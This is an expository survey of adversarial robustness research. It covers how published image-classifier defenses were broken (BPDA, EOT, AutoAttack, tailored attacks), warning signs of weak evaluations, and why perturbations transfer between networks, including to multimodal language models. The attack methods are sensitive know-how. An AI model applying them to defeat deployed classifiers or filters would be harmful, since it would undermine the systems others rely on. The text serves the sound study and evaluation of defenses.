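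Occasionally, both proofs and attack results are available for the same classifier. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier that its developers had trained so that its robustness could be proved for individual images. At ε = 0.3, the proofs covered 93.32% of the test images. The developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, but Croce and Hein's attacks lowered this to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy at this budget therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, and the developers' figure was at least 2.4 percentage points too high.

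## Why a white-box attack can fail on a network that is not robust

Developers of a defense usually report its robust accuracy, but their figure can be far too high if their attack searched poorly for adversarial examples. In 2018 and 2020, two groups of researchers tested 22 published defenses with their own attacks and found that 20 of the defenses were weaker than reported.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They defeated six of the defenses completely and one partly, and the two that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defenses to cover a range of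 ideas and lowered the accuracy of every one. Neither set is a random sample, so these results don't show what share of all defenses would fail, but all 22 had passed peer review at major conferences.

The most common problem was gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the input gradient is useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defense makes it unavoidable.

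### Saturated losses

Some defenses make a network so confident in its predictions that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked trains a network to place each image's features near a fixed center for its class, then picks the class with the nearest center. They found that the network's largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. This gap is about twice the size at which the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

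Dividing the logits by a large constant helped only a little, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. The attack that worked bypassed the probabilities. With g(x) for the features and $\mu_i$ for the center of a wrong class i, it minimized

$$\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

for each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

### Gradients that are missing or wrong

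A defense can also block the gradient with an operation that has no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues call the result a shattered gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero, but once the value passes 0.7 the seventh entry jumps from zero to one.

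An attacker can get around such a block by approximating the operation that causes it with a smooth function. The attacker runs the image through the real network, including that operation, but uses the smooth function's derivative in its place when applying the chain rule backward. For thermometer encoding, a gradual ramp can replace each jump. Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

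It is especially simple for defenses that clean the image, for instance by JPEG compression, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The cleaning step g returns nearly the same image, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. This makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

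Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which BPDA reduced to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves by itself. Athalye and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the weak attack that generated the training examples, since a network trained only on weak attacks doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

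A defense can block a white-box attack by accident. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues studied combines many classifiers, and its code applied a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in succession, which made the gradient numerically unstable. When they removed the unnecessary operations and switched to a margin loss, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels, with five random starts per label, lowered it to below 5%.

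Another defense, k-winners-take-all, deliberately makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch on different units and make the loss jump. Between jumps the loss is roughly flat, and the gradient describes only that flat region. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. On an adversarially trained network with this defense, their attack reduced accuracy under attack from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

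### Randomness

Some defenses make random changes to the image or the network each time they run. A gradient then describes only one random draw, and a perturbation that works on that draw may fail on the next. The remedy is to average over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(f_r(x),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\ell(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

where $f_r$ is the network under random draw r. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT).

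One defense that Athalye and colleagues examined switches off randomly chosen units in every layer. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defense resizes and pads the image at random, and its developers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

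A white-box attack can fail because it averages the wrong thing. Mixup Inference is a defense that blends each input with other images. Its developers tested it by running several ordinary attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, and they reported about 57% accuracy. If each of those attacks fails, there is little reason to expect their average to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending step at every iteration, and accuracy dropped to 43.9%. The same network without the blending had 42.5% accuracy, so the blending added almost nothing, though the network's adversarial training still helped.

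### Very long computations

PixelDefend, a 2018 defense, searches around each input for an image to which a generative model assigns a high probability, and classifies that image instead. Computing the gradient through the search requires multiplying the derivatives of all its stages. If each of 100 stages has a derivative of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰. Derivatives above 1 can instead make the product very large.

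PixelDefend's developers had ruled out an attack on the complete system partly for this reason. BPDA skips the loop in the backward pass, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defense they only partly defeated, works in a similar way on handwritten digits. They found adversarial examples that a perfect version of its cleaning step would leave unchanged, but the real step is imprecise and often altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

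### Too few steps, or the wrong goal

Even with a usable gradient, an attack can stop too early. The original evaluation of one ensemble defense used 10 steps of ε/10 each. These steps total ε, so a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range can only reach the middle. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with the developers' settings | 48% |
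| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| The longer steps, 50 iterations | 20% |
| The longer steps, 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs of 250 iterations | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards. A different attack starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary back towards the original. The developers had also tried several attacks, but most were closely related to PGD and failed for the same reason.

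An attack can also fail because it optimizes the wrong objective, even if it converges. One detector adds noise to each input and rejects the input if the logits shift in a suspicious way. It can catch PGD examples because the network misclassifies them with unusually high confidence. It can also catch examples from attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, because these lie so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its logits, averaging over the noise. The resulting examples always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them, although its developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

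### AutoAttack

Researchers design an adaptive attack after a defense is complete, using full knowledge of how the defense works. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no developers of defenses tried adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Many of these attempts were inadequate because the developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

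In the same year, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a test that runs four attacks with fixed settings so that anyone can use it without tuning.

| Part | Effort per image | Why it is included |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 iterations | It works best on randomized defenses |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | 9 target labels × 100 iterations | Rescaled logits don't weaken it |
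| Targeted FAB | 9 target labels × 100 iterations | It searches for the nearest adversarial example |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | It needs no gradient |

Square Attack is a score-based query attack. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the class scores in the attacker's favor. It needs many queries, but a blocked gradient doesn't affect it.

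An image counts as correctly classified under AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the accuracy of four defended networks under each attack. The first three networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center-based or similar training loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
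| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training variant | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.3%, while Square Attack lowered it the most. On the adversarial training variant, targeted Auto-PGD and FAB gave nearly equal accuracies but succeeded on partly different images, so the combined accuracy is more than two percentage points below either.

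Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the other network, it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable part of AutoAttack and was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, whereas the part that used cross-entropy loss was 89 points behind on one network.

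AutoAttack is slow because it takes up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries per image. On 29 leading adversarially trained networks, Xie and colleagues' single attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's results in about 3% of the running time. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, their attack gave lower accuracies than AutoAttack on all 29 networks in a quarter of the time.

Randomized defenses need a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every Auto-PGD step, evaluated each Square Attack change over 20 runs of the network, and left out FAB. Accuracy under this version was still below the reported figure in all nine randomized cases, and more than 10 points below in seven.

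A defense may also need to be tested with an attack designed for it. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defense to 18.5%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%, though the two groups may have tested different trained copies. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, which narrows their disagreement with Tramèr and colleagues. If an unusual defense keeps high accuracy under AutoAttack, a better attack may still reduce it.

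### Warning signs

Some attack results can only come from a poor search, whatever the defense. Athalye and colleagues list the first five below, and Tramèr and colleagues add the last.

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps do.
- Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the perturbation. The defense with the unstable logarithms kept nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every image the same uniform grey.
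- A much larger budget brings no more successes. FGSM showed this in Kurakin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, where the network had no defense at all, so the fault can lie with the attack alone.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A black-box attack, such as a transfer attack, beats the white-box attack.
- An attack designed for the defense does no better than one that ignores it.

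A transfer attack should never beat a good white-box search at the same budget, for a simple reason. Let $\delta_s$ be a perturbation within the budget that the attacker computed on a surrogate. It is one of the perturbations that the white-box attacker could have chosen, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\;\ge\;\ell(f(x+\delta_s),y)$$

If $\delta_s$ fools the victim model, an adversarial example exists within the budget, and a complete search would have found one. Real searches aren't complete, but a white-box attacker can always test $\delta_s$ directly or start PGD from it.

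Before anyone broke thermometer encoding, a transfer attack had already lowered its accuracy more than a white-box attack did. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack, but adversarial examples generated on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%. The white-box attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test images.

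The absence of this sign is weak evidence of robustness, because transfer attacks are often weak. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack can't expose a false claim of, say, 40% robust accuracy. The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all relied on transfer from separately trained copies of the network and did not reveal how weak the network was.

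### What the path of an attack adds

The path of an attack might hold further clues that the final accuracy does not include. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three versions of a small network that classifies greyscale images of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The robust accuracies below come from PGD with three random starts.

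| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then followed attacks at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes from this that loss curves are not a reliable way to rank networks by robustness. But the losses were measured at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are to be expected.

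The result on gradients is better supported. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, even though the second was slightly more robust at this budget. A steady gradient direction is therefore not a reliable sign of robustness, at least for this small network.

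Durgule found that the step at which the label first changes separated the networks most clearly. This measure overlaps with robust accuracy, because the images whose label doesn't change in any of the 20 steps are the ones the network still classifies correctly. The study didn't include AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might lower the 68.2% as well.

### Accuracies on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defended networks under fixed norms and budgets. Its operators exclude classifiers with zero gradients and welcome results from adaptive attacks. The table shows AutoAttack results for the most robust leaderboard networks that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 and for the most robust networks that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. Later entries may have surpassed the 2024 results.

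| Data and L∞ budget | Best in 2020 tests | Best in 2024 tests | Clean accuracy of the 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.5% | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.4% | 42.7% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 27.6% | 58.3% | 81.1% |

The ImageNet comparison is rough because Croce and Hein tested only one network at that budget. Both ImageNet figures were also measured with half the perturbation allowed for the CIFAR figures.

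Xie and colleagues combined their attack with 16 others on the ten CIFAR-10 networks, and accuracy under the combined attack was never more than one percentage point below accuracy under AutoAttack. This suggests that the accuracy figures for conventional adversarially trained networks are close to the lowest that current attacks can reach. But all 17 attacks follow gradients, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

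Progress on these benchmarks covers a narrow set of conditions. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), adversarial training is still robust in tests, but it is hard to scale to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and is ineffective against kinds of perturbation absent from training. The protection can be narrow even within one norm. Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 mostly failed at ε = 0.2. Defenses with mathematical guarantees don't depend on whether an attack's search succeeds, but according to the May 2026 paper, the guarantees typically cover perturbations smaller than those that people fail to notice.

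## Why an attack made on one network works on another

An attacker computes a transfer attack using only the surrogate's gradient. Random perturbations of the same size do almost no damage, as Szegedy and colleagues' noise tests showed, so if a perturbation fools both networks, they probably have something in common. Researchers have looked for this similarity in the networks' gradients, the position of their decision boundaries and the features they learn from data.

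### Agreement between gradients

The linear approximation behind FGSM also applies to the victim model. Write $\ell_v$ for the victim's loss and $\ell_s$ for the surrogate's. For a small perturbation,

$$\ell_v(x+\delta)\approx \ell_v(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell_v(x)$$

The attacker doesn't have the victim's gradient and follows the surrogate's instead. Under an L2 budget that means a step of length ε along $\nabla_x\ell_s$, which changes the victim's loss by

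$$\Delta\ell_v\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell_v\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has cos θ = 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box increase that the transfer attack keeps. At a right angle the attack does nothing, to first order.

Even a modest cosine helps the attacker a lot. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.018. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 gives the attacker only a fifth of the white-box increase, but that is about 11 times what a random direction would typically give.

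Under an L∞ budget, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. In the earlier cat-and-dog classifier, whose weights all have the same size, a perturbation of 8/255 moves the score by 0.96 if every sign is right, and the answer changes once the score moves by 0.5. If a fraction p of the signs are right, the score moves by (2p − 1) × 0.96, so the surrogate must get about 76% of them right to change the answer. At 16/255, 63% is enough, which is one reason attacks with larger budgets transfer better.

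Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the formula for the change in loss and defined three quantities that affect transfer:

- The size of the victim's input gradient. A large gradient means that any well-aligned perturbation raises the loss more, whatever the surrogate.
- The alignment of the two gradients, cos θ.
- The variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point varies between surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If it is high, the attack may climb to a maximum that exists only in one copy.

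The tests used classifiers that separate handwritten 8s from 9s. The victim and the surrogate were each trained on a different set of 5,900 digits, and the attacker made no queries. The tests compared support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a more complex and a less complex version. The less complex version usually came from stronger regularization, a training penalty that favors smoother functions.

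Attacks kept significantly more of their white-box error when transferred between models with better-aligned gradients. Within each type of model that has usable gradients, the less complex version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Less complex models were also better surrogates on average, and their losses varied less. Gradient sizes could be meaningfully compared only between models of the same type, because one logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors.

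These were small models, and the largest neural network in the digit tests had two hidden layers of 50 units. The cosine at the original image may also be a poor guide to a long attack, because the gradient can turn sharply after a single step, as it did in one of Durgule's networks. An attacker without access to the victim can't measure the alignment. The formula shows how much agreement an attack needs, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should agree.

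### Nearby decision boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many directions fool two networks at once. They counted perpendicular directions, so that no direction is a mixture of the others. If a perturbation with budget ε must raise the loss by γ to change the label, its cosine with the gradient g must be at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖). The squared cosines between any one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can meet that condition. For example, a required cosine of 0.2 allows at most 25 directions.

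They applied this to networks that classify MNIST digits, with an L2 budget of 5. The last two columns of the table show how often a random combination of the directions fooled each network.

| Type of network | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Random combination, surrogate | Random combination, victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
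| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Adversarial examples fill a broad region, and two networks can share a large part of it. The overlap was much smaller for the convolutional networks, which are more like the image classifiers in use. The perturbation budget was also large, enough to change each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 if spread evenly.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far one must move from a digit to reach each model's decision boundary. Along a neural network's own adversarial direction, its boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary was about 0.32 from the first. On average, a perturbation that goes a fifth further than needed to cross the first boundary therefore crosses both. This supports the earlier explanation of why Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged perturbations transferred so much better than the smallest ones. The gaps were much larger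 when a support vector machine served as the surrogate.

The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as towards the nearest digit of another class. This suggests that they are close because the networks learned the same task. A related test used a perturbation built without any model. It moved each image of a 3 or a 7 a distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, towards the other class.

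| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

People could still easily read the shifted digits, but all four models misclassified some of them, so part of the models' shared vulnerability comes directly from the data.

Even so, adversarial examples for one vulnerable model don't have to work on another. On the unmodified 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. Tramèr and colleagues then added a mark to two pixels in the center of every image, allowing pixel values to be negative. The two values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this mark because neither pixel predicts the class by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply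 the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model, and reversing the relation between the two center pixels fooled the quadratic one. The models relied on different features, and neither attack worked on the other model. Although the dataset is artificial, the result shows that two accurate, vulnerable models for the same task do not always share adversarial examples.

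### Features that both networks learn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that real datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools both.

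For two classes labeled y = ±1, a feature is any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

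Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. Save the altered image with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

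To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. The labels are random, so only the perturbations connect the images to their labels. The new network still reached good accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images, which are real photographs. If the perturbations were specific to the first network, the new one should have done no better than guessing, so the "cat" perturbations must contain something that also occurs in real pictures of cats.

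In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features. They started with unrelated images and changed each one until its representation in an adversarially trained network was similar to that of a given training image. A new network trained normally on these images had good robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. The results were the same when the new networks had a different architecture.

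Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything that generalizes. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. Their account gives no reason to expect Nakkiran's examples to transfer.

Goh objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. A feature could combine a robust cue, such as fur, with a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The fur would make the feature useful and the pattern would make it easy to reverse, so it would count as non-robust even though nothing fragile in it predicts the class. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this. They reply that such combinations can't explain their experiment, because a network trained on the relabeled images would then learn only the useless pattern and fail on real photographs. The reply seems right for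 that experiment, but it doesn't establish how many adversarial examples rely on fragile patterns that predict the class and how many rely on patterns that don't.

It is also uncertain how invisible these features are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance for most of the images. The causes are still debated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. If this is the cause, attacks should transfer mainly between networks whose features overlap in similar ways.

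### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack that is stronger on the surrogate can be weaker on other networks, and shared features don't explain why. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, iterated FGSM had a large advantage over a single step. They also tested the same adversarial examples, made with a budget of 16/255, on other networks.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
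|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, 10 steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |

Iterating the attack doubled its success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on every other network. The usual explanation is that the perturbation overfits the surrogate, as a network can overfit its training set, and so works less well on the victim. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, the perturbation has 150,528 adjustable values, and the attacker fits them all to a single network. Extra steps can exploit details of that network that no other network shares.

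On this view, a surrogate whose loss changes a lot with its training sample is like a small, noisy training set, which fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that smoother surrogates work better. Techniques that reduce ordinary overfitting should also improve transfer. Gu and colleagues give this explanation for attacks that randomly resize and pad the image at each step, which are slightly weaker on the surrogate but transfer considerably better. Using several surrogates at once is like adding training data.

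Some of FGSM's advantage in the table may come from its larger perturbation rather than from overfitting by the iterated attack. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, apart from clipping, whereas iterated FGSM can change a pixel by much less when the gradient changes sign between steps. An attack can also fit the surrogate closely and still transfer well. With momentum added, iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images and VGG-16 on 57.9%, beating FGSM on both.

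### Architecture and training data

The same tests suggest that transfer depends on architecture. FGSM examples from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled three other convolutional networks on 33% to 55% of images and four vision transformers on 12% to 19%. Transformers process an image as a set of patches and may rely on different features. They may also be harder to fool with a single-step attack, and transfer rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

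Attacks can also transfer between models with much larger differences in design. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that Papernot and colleagues found transfer even between entirely different machine-learning methods. In one such case, Demontis and colleagues traced the transfer to a tree in a random forest that separated 8s from 9s. The tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and an attack computed on another model had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

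Evidence is mixed on how much transfer depends on the two networks sharing training data. In Szegedy and colleagues' test with the smallest successful perturbations, training the second network on the other half of the data reduced transfer far more than changing its layer sizes did. Demontis and colleagues always trained the surrogate and the victim on different images of digits, yet their attacks transferred well, and cutting the surrogate's data to a fifth made little difference. However, their attacks used the whole perturbation budget, so they could push an input further than was needed to cross the surrogate's decision boundary. An attacker may therefore need only a modest amount of similar data, at least when the task is simple and the budget is large.

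### Adversarially trained surrogates and victims

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports a much larger test of how defenses affect transfer, with nine attacks and 181 networks. The defended networks came from RobustBench. The table gives the victims' average error rate over the nine attacks, and its last column uses the defended surrogate with median robustness.

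| Victims and budget | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: 12 undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: 66 defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255: 68 undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255: 17 defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Transfer attacks worked best when the surrogate and victim were both defended or both undefended. Attacks generated on undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 networks by only 2.5 percentage points. Most published tests use only undefended surrogates, which makes defended networks look safer against transfer attacks than they are.

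To estimate the size of this mistake, Fenaux and colleagues modeled a game in which the defender chooses a defended or an undefended network, and the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate without knowing the defender's choice. On CIFAR-10, the best attack gave defended networks an average error of 29.47% when the attacker could use defended surrogates, compared with 16.89% when it could use only undefended ones. On ImageNet, allowing defended surrogates raised the expected error by 4.22 points.

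The group mainly asked whether a defender should reveal that a network is defended. By revealing it, the defender lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet when the attacker could also choose the attack. The loss was probably this small because a sensible attacker already assumes a defense. In the ImageNet game, the attacker's best strategy was to use a defended surrogate about 96% of the time.

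The defended surrogate's robustness seemed to have little effect on how well attacks transferred. Across ten surrogates of increasing robustness, the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. Ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The LGV attack was an exception to this pattern. When generated on the median defended surrogate, it still caused an average error of 91.9% in undefended CIFAR-10 networks. LGV first trains the surrogate further without the defense, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes much of its robustness. If so, the surrogate's features when the attack is generated matter more than how it was originally trained.

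In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) argue that one reason for the matching effect is that networks trained to be robust become sensitive to the same parts of an image. They ran PGD at 4/255 on 500 photographs that every network in the comparison classified correctly.

| Surrogate | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Ordinary, three other architectures | 2.8% on average |
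| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.6% |
| Adversarially trained, four architectures | Adversarially trained, a different architecture | 5.8% on average |

A shared architecture was not enough for transfer, since almost nothing transferred from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained one. The transfer rate between adversarially trained networks was only 5.8%, barely above the 5.6% in the previous row. The difference appears when each transfer rate is compared with the white-box success rate on the same victim. White-box PGD succeeded on 100% of images for the ordinary ResNet-50 but on only 14% to 42% for the adversarially trained networks. Transfer between adversarially trained networks kept 12% to 23% of the white-box success rate, depending on the victim.

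OPS, an attack designed for transfer, did far better than plain PGD between ordinary networks (14.3% against 2.8%), but no better between robust networks, at 5.9%. Attacks may overfit less to robust networks, because the gradients of these networks depend less on details that other networks lack.

Wang and colleagues compared the networks' sensitivity directly. They recorded whether the input gradient was positive, negative or close to zero for every pixel and color channel, and computed the cosine between the maps of two networks. The cosine was near zero for two ordinary networks and for mixed pairs, but positive for robust pairs. This coarse measure of gradient alignment agrees with the transfer results.

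The pattern was stronger in multimodal models, which are language models that also take images. The models tested had the same language model but different vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into features. Attacks made on a model with an ordinary encoder succeeded on at most 0.6% of questions when the victim had a robust one. Attacks transferred between three robust encoders succeeded on 6.0% to 11.8%, and the highest of these rates were close to the white-box rates of 12.8% to 13.8%. All the encoders had the same architecture, which may have helped the attacks transfer.

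The study found an average success rate of 80.4% in tests on purifiers, which are defenses that clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. The attacker computed the perturbation through one purifier and applied it to eight others and to the unprotected classifier. All of them used the same classifier, so the attacker had full access to that part of the victim. Sharing a classifier wasn't enough by itself, since attacks computed through simple blurring filters succeeded on only 7% to 16% of images against four of the five purifiers based on diffusion models. But the 80.4% figure doesn't show how often attacks would succeed if the victim's classifier were different too.

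With a larger perturbation budget, a robust surrogate can be very effective against ordinary victims. PGD on an adversarially trained Swin network at 16/255 fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images on average, whereas PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three others on 6.2%. Wang and colleagues warn that such a large perturbation may simply damage the image, but size alone can't explain the difference because both attacks had the same budget. Probably the robust network's gradient changes features that ordinary networks also use, and reversing those features takes a larger perturbation than Fenaux and colleagues allowed.

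### Which explanation covers which result

The explanations are mostly compatible because they address different parts of the problem. Shared features could explain why the two networks' gradients align and their decision boundaries lie close together, while overfitting concerns how the attacker searches.

| Result | Explanation that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged perturbations transfer better | Nearby boundaries | The extra length crosses the gap between them |
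| A network learns real classes from relabeled adversarial images | Shared features | The perturbations contain patterns found in natural images |
| The two models trained on marked digits don't share attacks | Shared features | Each model relies on a pattern that the other ignores |
| Iterated FGSM transfers worse than FGSM | Overfitting, perhaps with a difference in perturbation size | More steps fit the perturbation to one network |
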